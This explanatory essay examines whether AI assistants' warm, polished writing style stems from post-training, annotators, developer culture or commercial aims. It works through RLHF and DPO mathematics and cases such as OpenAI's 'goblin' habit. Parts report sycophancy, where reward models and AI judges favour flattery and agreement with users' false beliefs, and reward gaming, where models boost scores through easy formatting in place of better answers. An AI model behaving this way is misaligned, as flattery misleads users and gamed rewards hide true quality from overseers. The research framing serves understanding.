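# Whether AI assistants' writing style reflects the culture and commercial aims of their final training

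## The claim and the training stages it concerns

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The assistants' prose has a recognisable style, which some critics call Californian and others compare with advertising. Many of these critics blame the last part of the models' training, in which a company turns a general text predictor into a product. They think the style reflects the people who do that work and what their employers want from it. The style may also be spreading to human writers. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes a University of Southern California study of scientific journals, local news and social media, which found that the variety of writing styles dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release.

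The complaints vary. In *ChatGPT is a narcissist*, an article for the British magazine The Spectator, Murkett (2025) describes fawning pleasantries, a neat bulleted summary and an invitation to keep talking. Murkett finds the friendliness "uniquely un-British" and quotes the end of a reply to a question about relationships, "no judgment, just holding space". *Why chatbots annoy*, a blog post by Techlimitics, objects to praise such as "You nailed it", which it likens to that of a "smarmy, desperate salesperson". In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the media literacy teacher Alex Mahadevan worries about "LinkedIn posts everywhere all the time" and about crime stories that read like police press releases.

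That makes at least four traits (warmth, praise, uplift and polish), and they don't always appear together. In *The OpenAI house style is exhausting*, Goedecke describes a long Reddit comment that tells a stranger off. Nothing in it is warm, but Goedecke recognised it as ChatGPT's from its rhythm of a short sentence, a sharp contrast and a closing one-liner. Goedecke adds that Claude did not write like this at the time, when OpenAI's models were GPT-4o and its near relatives.

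In linguistics, a register is a variety of language used in a particular kind of situation, such as legal prose, advertising copy or friendly chat. The critics use "Californian tone" to mean a warm, informal, upbeat and therapeutic manner that they associate with the US West Coast and its technology firms.

### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pre-training, by far the largest stage. The developer runs a model over a vast body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts it until it predicts the next token well. A token is a word or a chunk of one. As Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, repeating the prediction token by token produces a whole text. This stage produces a base model, which continues documents but has not been trained to answer people.

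Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, prints some answers that make the difference visible. The question asks for famous actors who started their careers on Broadway, and the models are two generations of Meta's Llama, each before and after final training. The Llama 2 base model gives four names in a short paragraph, adds a role for each, and stops. The Llama 3 base model never answers. It produces a new question, about plays that became films, and then describes Broadway as a famous street in New York, twice in the same words. That is less odd than it looks, since on a web page one question often follows another. The assistant versions of the two models behave almost identically: a line or two of introduction, then a numbered list of five actors with their stage credits. (The facts are unreliable throughout; the form is what matters.)

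Final training, which researchers call post-training, is everything that happens to the model between those two kinds of answer. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example conversations. Many of these come from annotators, people the developer or a contractor pays to write or judge answers. If enough examples answer a request for names with an introduction and a numbered list, that format becomes the model's most likely response to such requests.

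Developers then collect preference data. An annotator sees two answers to one prompt, such as the base model's paragraph about Broadway and the numbered list, and marks the better one. Written annotator guidelines define "better", though they can't settle every choice. Developers use many such records to train a reward model, which scores new answers as annotators would. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and uses the recorded pairs directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

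According to the publisher Manning's summary of the first chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, tuning on examples teaches basic format, while RLHF shapes style and can make answers warmer. The Broadway lists mostly show the change in format. Neither list is especially warm or praises the question, so tracing the origin of the warmth requires other prompts.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company deploying a model places before each conversation. It does not change the model itself. One example in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) instructs the model to be "enthusiastic and optimistic in all responses" and to use exclamation points. A company could therefore make an assistant cheerful without extra training, and the style people complain about in the ChatGPT app might come from its system prompt. Users' experience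 suggests that the prompt explains only part of the style. Goedecke found that changing the prompt toned the style down but did not remove it, and an expert in TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn't just hyping you up* says that a user who asks for a neutral tone is working against the model's training.

### Four claims in one

The critics' charge combines four claims: that final training sets an assistant's voice, that annotators pass on their own language, that the voice reflects the developer's cultural setting, and that it reflects the developer's commercial aims. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

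Lambert, who trains language models, makes about as strong a claim for the role of final training as anyone. *Why AI writing is mid* (2025), an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls the chatty style of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and the large Qwen models "a bit cringe" and says it is "almost entirely applied during post-training". If so, an assistant should show much more warmth and praise than its own base model on the same prompts, and two different final trainings should give the same base model different styles. There is evidence that final training can change style in this way. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers wrote instructions for producing warm text with contractions, an inclusive "we" and validation of the user's feelings, while changing only the style, and then trained models on the resulting text. This shows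 that researchers can train a model to write this way, but not that companies did so.

A base model that already had the habit would count against the claim. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports a small case of this kind. The paper compared essays on ten topics by the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, counting em dashes and markdown features (headings, bullets and bold type). The base model produced 28 markdown features and the assistant 5. Em dashes fell from four in about 8,000 words to none. In this model, final training reduced habits that readers tend to blame on it. Four dashes are very few, and punctuation is a very different trait from warmth, but the result shows that final training can change how often an existing habit appears without having created it. Noun-heavy constructions point the opposite way, since *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) found that base Llama models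 used them at rates closer to human writing than the tuned models did.

The claim about annotators is that they pass on their own English to the assistants. Companies often hire annotators in countries where labour is cheap, rather than in California, and Chooi names Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines. If the claim is right, features of the English spoken in those countries should appear in the assistants' writing and should change when the workforce changes. The popular example is "delve", which is supposedly a favourite word in Nigeria. The claim would be wrong if the same features appeared whoever did the judging. The annotators' influence is also easy to confuse with that of the company's guidelines, because an annotator in Nairobi who follows guidelines from San Francisco may be passing on San Francisco's taste.

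These two influences would work against each other on some features. Chooi describes written Nigerian English as formal and sparing with contractions, while the Californian tone is casual. Frequent contractions in an assistant's writing are therefore poor evidence of Nigerian influence, and stiff formality is poor evidence of Californian influence.

The essay *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing* gives the most developed argument that an assistant's style reflects its developer's cultural setting. It describes Claude, made by the San Francisco company Anthropic, as playing "an idealized liberal knowledge worker from Berkeley", but doesn't suppose that Anthropic asked for this. Tastes, politics and turns of phrase go together in human society, so a model that learns to value "human flourishing" also picks up clues about the sort of person who says "human flourishing" rather than "the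 improvement of mankind". A few such clues in the final training data could lead the model to imitate a whole social milieu.

The essay supports this with a small experiment on a different assistant, Grok, which in July 2025 called itself "MechaHitler". The author gave a Llama base model part of the system prompt that Grok's maker, xAI, had published, along with sample dialogues built from replies to an Elon Musk post asking for "divisive facts". The base model reproduced Grok's answers. A reader objected that the stand-in names, "Grak" and "XYZAI", invited a parody of Grok. The effect recurred with neutral names, but it took more tries. This is decent evidence that a little text can be enough to produce a whole character. The evidence about Claude is weaker, and it largely concerns stated tastes rather than writing style. Claude listed San Francisco among its dream cities, and a favourite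 Berkeley café kept coming up while the author, a longtime Berkeley resident, was discussing a story set there. Another reader suggested that Claude might be matching its user.

The cultural claim predicts that developers in other countries will produce assistants with different manners, and that American manners will persist where they don't fit. Northwoods Sentinel's *Your AI Has an Accent You Didn't Choose* (2026) gives an anecdote of such a misfit. Its author was setting up an assistant for someone used to Finnish norms, under which sitting quietly is a way of keeping company, and the assistant filled the silences with "Take your time — I'm here." But the essay attributes this to American data in general, not to final training. Lambert's list is also a problem for the claim, because DeepSeek and Qwen are Chinese and Lambert hears the same style in them as in GPT-5. Even if the tone were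 clearly American, it might not be specifically Californian.

The last claim, about commercial aims, has two versions that people often confuse. In Murkett's version, the company wants the flattery because satisfied users come back and their activity attracts investors. Ordinary Intelligence's *"Personalities" in LLMs* similarly treats RLHF as the stage where a company decides how its product should feel. In Lambert's version, the cause is closer to neglect, because companies tune for an average user, style competes with many other objectives, annotators paid by the item have little reason to spend time on a rich answer, and there is no money in good prose. Read Max's *Will A.I. writing ever be good?* (2025) agrees and compares the result with the smooth, knowing blurbs that overworked editors wrote on deadline for the front of magazines.

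If companies want the flattery, it should change with their business targets, so a company that starts rewarding return visits should get a more flattering model. If the style comes from neglect, models should sound bland wherever developers train for average approval, including at a nonprofit laboratory. Both explanations would be weaker if models built without regard for user ratings or growth sounded the same, provided they had not learned from commercial models. Customers' tastes also complicate the question, since Goedecke thinks many users prefer Claude because it lacks ChatGPT's style.

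### Rival explanations

Some critics who find the prose American or similar to advertising don't blame final training. In *The AI is an American*, Bjarnason (2023) calls the writing of these systems "extremely American" in style, structure and tone, but attributes this almost entirely to the text that models learn from. Bjarnason argues that the United States is a low-context culture, where people expect a text to spell out whatever matters. If an employee mentions that a business trip falls on a daughter's birthday, an American boss takes this as information and perhaps apologises, while a boss in a high-context culture takes it as a request to move the trip. Bjarnason reasons that because American writing states more of its context explicitly, it should influence a model more during training, and other kinds of English get lost.

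Bjarnason offers no measurements and is inconsistent about what the American quality is. Bjarnason first identifies it as style and tone, but later predicts that British and Indian offices using a chatbot will sound American "Not in the writing style, but in the amount of context". The later claim is about explicitness, which is separate from tone, since an assistant could be very explicit and still quite cold.

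Techlimitics also blames the web, particularly its American marketing copy, and Search Engine Journal adds speeches and video transcripts. An example in Chooi's appendix supports them. The Llama 3 base model, which had not yet had final training, was asked for an engaging travel post about Hawaii. It first added a line to the request, calling for search-engine optimisation and a conclusion, then began the post with "Aloha, fellow travelers!" and went on to a "dream destination" and a "tropical paradise". The prompt invited promotional writing, however, so similar enthusiasm about a dry subject such as tax forms would be stronger evidence for the web-text explanation. Training data can also introduce a Bay Area slant. Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* (2026) reports a study of 91 US cities in which ChatGPT often favoured San Francisco, and attributes this to Silicon Valley's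 presence in the training data. That slant is in content rather than tone.

The tone may also come from the job itself. Anyone who answers strangers all day without seeing their faces has reason to be polite, explicit and encouraging. If so, the tone should appear as soon as a model acts as an assistant, whoever trained it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that a base model can already serve as a rudimentary assistant if its input looks like a dialogue. One early setup put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. But the model will continue the tone of those samples, so a fair test needs a much barer prompt. This explanation also can't account for why two assistants that do the same work sound different.

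Assistants may also sound alike because they learn from one another. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is common enough that Lambert's textbook gives it a chapter, which covers models as recent as DeepSeek V4, according to Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook* (2026). The teacher can be a developer's own model, so distillation alone doesn't prove copying between companies. Copying can also be unintentional, because AI-written text online can end up in later pre-training data. The Reuters Institute cites web-crawl data in which AI wrote a narrow majority of new online articles. If copying is the cause, a model should resemble its particular teacher more than it resembles other assistants. Copying would explain a shared tone in Chinese and American models, but not where the first model got it.

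The web-text explanation and the final-training claim can both be partly right. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training and that final training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that account, the web supplied the salesperson, the therapist and the Finnish friend who sits in silence, and the developer's choices made some of them more likely to answer than others. The three researchers say they are unsure how complete the account is. If it is right, a base model's brochure prose shows that the style was available before final training, but doesn't explain why an assistant would use it to answer a question about tax.

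## How a slight preference in training becomes a habit of style

Weak preferences among annotators can be enough to give an assistant a style that readers often recognise within a sentence or two. In an experiment by Juzek and Ward (2025), *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, raters preferred research summaries with more of the words that a tuned Llama model overuses, but only by 52.4% to 47.6%. Juzek and Ward suspect that such slight preferences become habits when developers train on them at scale. The standard mathematics of preference training explains how this could happen.

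### From an annotator's choice to a changed model

The usual model of an annotator's choice, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, gives every answer a score, its reward. Let A and B be two answers to the same prompt, with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set it out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

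$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function turns any number, here the gap between two answers' rewards, into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability. To train a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

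RLHF weighs those rewards against a penalty for drifting away from where the assistant started. It tries to maximise

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a copy from before this stage, usually the model that SFT produced. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. It is the average of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without a penalty the assistant could settle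 on a single high-scoring answer.

The best possible model for this objective has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Shifting a little probability onto an answer gains that answer's reward, at a cost that rises with how much the answer's probability has already grown. If one answer still offered a better net return than another, it would pay to shift more probability onto it. At the optimum, then, the net return is the same for every answer. This means that $\log \pi$ equals $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ plus $r/\beta$ plus a constant, or

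$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned model's probability for an answer is therefore proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. DPO aims at the same optimum.

For two answers to one prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

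$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

The gap between the rewards sits in an exponent, and a small $\beta$ makes that exponent large.

### What 52.4% becomes

If A and B differ only in that A has the favoured wording, and annotators pick A 52.4% of the time, the first formula implies a reward gap equal to the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096. Training then multiplies the odds of the favoured wording by $e^{0.96}$, about 2.6, at $\beta = 0.1$, and by $e^{1.92}$, about 6.8, at $\beta = 0.05$. The effect on the assistant's prose depends on how common the wording was before this training.

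| Share of answers with the favoured wording before | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 22.5% | 43.1% |
| 50% | 52.4% | 72.3% | 87.2% |

The annotators' odds were about 1.10 to 1, and the multiplier is that number raised to the power $1/\beta$, which is 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 20 at $\beta = 0.05$. If the assistant starts with even odds, it ends up with the annotators' split only when $\beta = 1$.

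Reward gaps for separate features can also add up. If annotators favour an opening compliment, a bulleted list and a closing offer of help each by this same small margin, and the three rewards add together, the odds of an answer with all three rather than none grow about 18-fold at $\beta = 0.1$. A recognisable style combines several features, so this effect may matter more than the growth of any one word.

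Values of $\beta$ this small are ordinary. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used 0.1 for DPO and started at 0.01 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. At 0.01 the formula would multiply the odds in the example by nearly 15,000. An increase that large is unlikely in practice, because the formula describes the result of training all the way to the optimum.

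Without the penalty, a model trained to maximise reward will always give the answer most annotators prefer, even if the split is 51% to 49%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use this example in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They call the near-disappearance of minority tastes "preference collapse", and prove that the penalty doesn't prevent it, even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In a milder example, people prefer apples to oranges by 70% to 30%, but the model's preference is 90% to 10%. From even starting odds, the formula gives that result at a $\beta$ of about 0.39, which is high by the standards of actual training. Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, and by their measure this brought two small models 29% and 41% closer to the preferences in the reward model. So some of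 the exaggeration results from what developers choose to maximise.

### Where the arithmetic is too simple

The worked example assumes that all annotators share one scale of rewards, that the reward model has learned their choices exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. It also assumes that the two answers differ in only one word or phrase. The summaries in Juzek and Ward's experiment differed in many words, so the gap of 0.096 is the combined value of all those differences, and the value of "nuanced" or "underscore" alone could be much smaller or even negative.

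*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that the average preference can mislead too. The effect of training depends on the average of the log-odds, which gives great weight to rare but lopsided choices. Suppose that, for one prompt, the cheerful answer wins 55% of the time in 95 of every 100 pairs. In the other five, where the cheer is badly misplaced, it wins 1% of the time. Its overall win rate is 52.3%, nearly the same as in the worked example, but its average log-odds are slightly below zero, so gentle training would make cheerfulness rarer.

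Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change in sycophancy, in the narrow sense of agreeing with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from a model, kept the one with the highest reward, and repeated this with larger samples. Agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward had favoured it and less common on the others. Selecting for reward can therefore also suppress a habit, which may be why a Llama model in *The Last Fingerprint* lost its bullets and em dashes in final training.

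Their formula for the size of the change contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the reference model already shows the behaviour, so the change is zero when $p$ is zero. Preference training can thus make a warm manner dominant, but that manner must first come from the web text or the example conversations in SFT. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when two answers earn equal rewards, training leaves their relative odds unchanged for any value of $\beta$. If annotators don't care whether an answer sounds American, an American tone that the reference model learned from web text should therefore survive this stage.

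### Why repetition costs nothing

Annotators compare two answers to one prompt, so they don't get the chance to mark down a phrase for appearing in too many conversations. The reward model likewise scores one answer at a time, $r(x,y)$. If "Great question!" adds 0.096 to the score in one conversation, it adds just as much in the next million. The penalty term does take account of the whole spread of answers, but it only pulls the assistant back towards the reference model, so it preserves any repetition that model already has. Regular users see the same phrases again and again, which helps to explain how they can be sick of phrases that annotators liked.

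The clearest measurement of this kind of repetition comes from fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used five slightly different prompts to collect 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Elara", "keeper" and "lighthouse", and half had a lighthouse. Any one of these stories might please an annotator who hadn't read the others.

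The Allen Institute publishes its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of the words. They were rare in its model's pre-training text and in published novels. Even in the final training data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories, or 3.8%, contained any of the eleven. The share rose from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. Training seems to have amplified a minor pattern, but Hamilton and Mimno didn't test this by retraining a model without those stories. They guess that training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories, which leaves the lighthouse as a safe choice. If so, the preference was about content, and the names and setting were a side effect.

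Annotators may also favour sameness directly. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. The formula shows why this would narrow a model's range. If an answer's reward includes a small bonus for being probable under the reference model, training raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than one, which makes common answers more common. With a bonus of 0.1 times the log-probability and $\beta = 0.1$, that power is 2, and a 60–40 split between two phrasings becomes 69–31. More data would not help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias.

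Other stages besides preference training can narrow a model, though some evidence singles out preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it, so that after training, the answers to any one question all meant the same thing for 40 to 79% of the questions in one test. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 through the same sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. The two versions lost variety differently, which is evidence against a purely mathematical explanation. The training method makes strong habits possible, but the data still determines which habits form and when.

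### Lists, bold type and exclamation marks

Formatting preferences are the easiest to trace from data to reward model to assistant, because a program can count formatting features. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues did this for seven features. In nearly 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, 18.5% of the preferred answers contained exclamation marks, compared with 15.8% of the rejected ones. The preferred answers were also about 30 words longer. These differences are small and don't isolate the effect of formatting, since a longer answer may simply be better.

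For each feature, the researchers therefore built 200 pairs of texts that differed only in that feature, and gave them to several models that developers use as judges. A judge with no preference would choose each version about half the time. The table shows how often four of these models chose the version with the feature.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
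| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 85% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

All four favoured bold type, but they differed on the features closest to the critics' complaint. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic rewarded exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, while ArmoRM marked both down. An assistant's cheerfulness could therefore depend on which judge its developer used. It also need not closely reflect any person's taste, since GPT-4's preferences were generally stronger than those of the human voters.

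Very little data was needed to produce such a bias. Zhang and colleagues first trained a reward model on 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed the features they were studying. It chose almost evenly between answers with and without lists, picking those with lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. When these made up 0.14% of the data, or roughly a hundred pairs, that rate rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%. For bold type, the same 0.7% share raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

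When the researchers trained assistants with the biased reward models, lists and bold type became more common in their answers. Training that repeatedly generated new answers and scored them, as PPO does, exaggerated the formatting more than a single pass of DPO over a fixed set. The researchers' explanation is that a model can add bold type much more easily than it can improve its reasoning, so it first learns to increase its reward through formatting. An opening compliment is just as easy to add, though the researchers didn't test compliments.

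These were small models, and the researchers planted the bias on purpose. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for biases that no one had planted. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one trait at a time and compared which versions reward models, AI judges and people preferred. They rewrote one plain answer about the benefits of exercise to begin "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and then praise the user's insightful question. Three AI judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering versions about 75 to 85% of the time, and people chose them about half the time. The four reward models chose flattery at close to the human rate, but they favored jargon and vagueness far too often, and their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of those pairs.

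Part of the cause was the data used to train the reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. By the same arithmetic, at $\beta = 0.1$, a 54.4% preference multiplies the odds about sixfold and a 65.5% preference about 600-fold, which would make the numbered lists in Chooi's Broadway example unsurprising. But the structured answers may also have been better organised or more complete. If so, 65.5% overstates the preference for the structure itself.

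On the rewritten pairs, the five traits had a weak negative correlation with human choices (−0.12 on average) and a clear positive one with a reward model's choices (+0.36). The worked example assumed that the reward model copied the annotators' preferences faithfully, but here it exaggerated them, so the example's figure of 2.6 might be too low. Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected the reward model by training it on added pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses, which reduced its disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% of cases.

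If companies use AI judges in place of annotators, an assistant can learn to flatter without any person having expressed a preference for flattery. The judge's preference does not have to come from its own final training either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that final training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes how much the model favours predictable writing as a judge.

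### OpenAI's goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 2026) is the most detailed account of such a habit in a commercial assistant. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI remarks that one "little goblin" in an answer can be charming.

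Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found most of them in responses from Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt described a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

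The system prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making it worse. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Nobody had asked the model to mention goblins, but a creature metaphor is presumably an easy way to seem playful, much as bold type is an easy way to seem organised.

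The reward applied only to training under the Nerdy prompt. But OpenAI found that, during training, the creature words also increased in answers without that prompt, by nearly the same relative proportion. The formula for the tuned model doesn't predict this, because it treats every prompt separately, and a reward under one prompt shouldn't change the answers to others. In a real model, the same network produces every answer, so a change that makes mentions of goblins more likely in one setting can make them more likely in another.

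The habit then got into the training data. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for SFT, and OpenAI describes a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The tic therefore turns up more often in the answers that the model generates during training, and some of those answers become SFT examples, which make the model readier still to produce it. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

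In the earlier formula, the loop raises $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the starting point for the next round. If SFT passed on all of a 2.6-fold increase in the odds and the next round applied the same reward, the odds after two rounds would be 6.8 times their original level, even though no one's preference had become stronger.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered the creature words out of its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. It launched without a Nerdy option, yet it used those words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI resorted to a standing instruction in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction.

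The case shows that a reward for one style can change how an assistant writes in general, and that the habit can outlast the feature it came from. OpenAI did not train a second model without the Nerdy reward for comparison, so it can't rule out that something else raised both rates. Still, it identified the reward that favoured the words, saw them spread beyond the prompt, and found them again in the next model's data. A reward for friendliness could plausibly spread in the same way, including to answers where users don't want friendliness.

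The case doesn't show that culture was the source. Goblins aren't characteristic of any regional English, and OpenAI does not report that annotators from any group favoured them. Its staff chose to offer a playful, nerdy character, which a critic might call a Silicon Valley taste. But the mentions of creatures were an accident, which the same staff spent months tracing and then tried to remove. The strength of a habit also doesn't show where it began, because a reward gap of 0.096 has the same effect whether it comes from the annotators' own English or from the company's guidelines.

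## What companies asked writers and raters to reward

OpenAI published some of its annotator guidelines in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI told annotators to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer used clear language, dealt with the question the user "meant to ask", and didn't ramble. Harmlessness included being kind to people and not denigrating them. The published rules contain no request for praise or enthusiasm.

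The rule with the most bearing on tone was the one for borderline cases. Annotators had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive "from a customer assistant who is trying to help you". They also ticked boxes for answers that were inappropriate for a customer assistant, or that expressed an opinion or a moral judgment. OpenAI had in effect given the model a service job, and people who picture someone in that job will probably favour polite, even-tempered answers. This fits the explanation that the tone comes from the work itself, except that here the company chose the work. (The published rules are from the final evaluation. For the training data, OpenAI had annotators put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and it kept revising the instructions.)

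InstructGPT's habit of hedging seems to come partly from an instruction to its annotators. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed the pumpkin's material among the unknowns. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility". They didn't test this by training a second model under different instructions. If they are right, the annotators applied a preference that came from the researchers, and training strengthened it. Their value of β was 0.02, so by the earlier arithmetic even a 52.4% preference for a habit would multiply its odds about 120-fold at the optimum.

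The model probably didn't learn chattiness from the example answers that annotators wrote for SFT. Most of these responded to prompts the annotators had also written, and half of those responses were 18 tokens or shorter. Some friendliness may have come from customers' prompts instead. The paper's illustrative prompts, which OpenAI based on real ones, include a chat with an assistant that is "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". Another sets up a reluctant, sarcastic bot called Marv. The customers weren't representative of people in general, since OpenAI had started its waiting list with its own employees.

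### Who the annotators were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. Nineteen answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, which fits four, four and three people. Seven other countries, of which only Zimbabwe is in Africa, accounted for 5% each, which fits one person per country. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a degree.

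The survey had no question about language, although Ouyang and colleagues describe the annotators as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that InstructGPT picked up Nigerian English, but half the workforce didn't respond, and it covers only one project at one time. OpenAI had surveyed 21 annotators for an earlier study of summaries, whom *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes as more likely to be White and American.

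OpenAI chose this project's annotators, including the Filipino ones, partly by how well their rankings of answers agreed with its researchers' own, with a soft cut-off at 75%. Annotators could also ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues write that they were aligning the model to "our preferences" as well as the annotators'.

OpenAI's screening of contractors may not have mattered much. A second, unscreened group preferred InstructGPT to its base model, GPT-3, about as often as the first group did. But GPT-3 often failed to do the task at all, so this comparison is weak evidence about tone. The screened annotators also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which left some room for personal or regional taste.

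### Labelling toxic text

Discussions of annotators' English often mention Kenya because of a contract that did not involve rating chat answers. In January 2023, Time reported that OpenAI had paid the outsourcing firm Sama to have workers in Kenya label passages about sexual abuse, violence and hate speech, for less than $2 an hour. OpenAI used the labels to train a detector for such text. The reporting revealed important facts about pay and distress, but it is poor evidence about style, because a worker who marks a passage as violent has little chance to pass on a favourite word or a level of formality.

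Annotators on Google's Gemini choose between answers, at least officially, by how well they fit a set of guidelines. In a Guardian report reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a worker for the contractor GlobalLogic describes receiving a prompt and two answers, choosing the one that best fitted the guidelines, and rating it on any violations of them.

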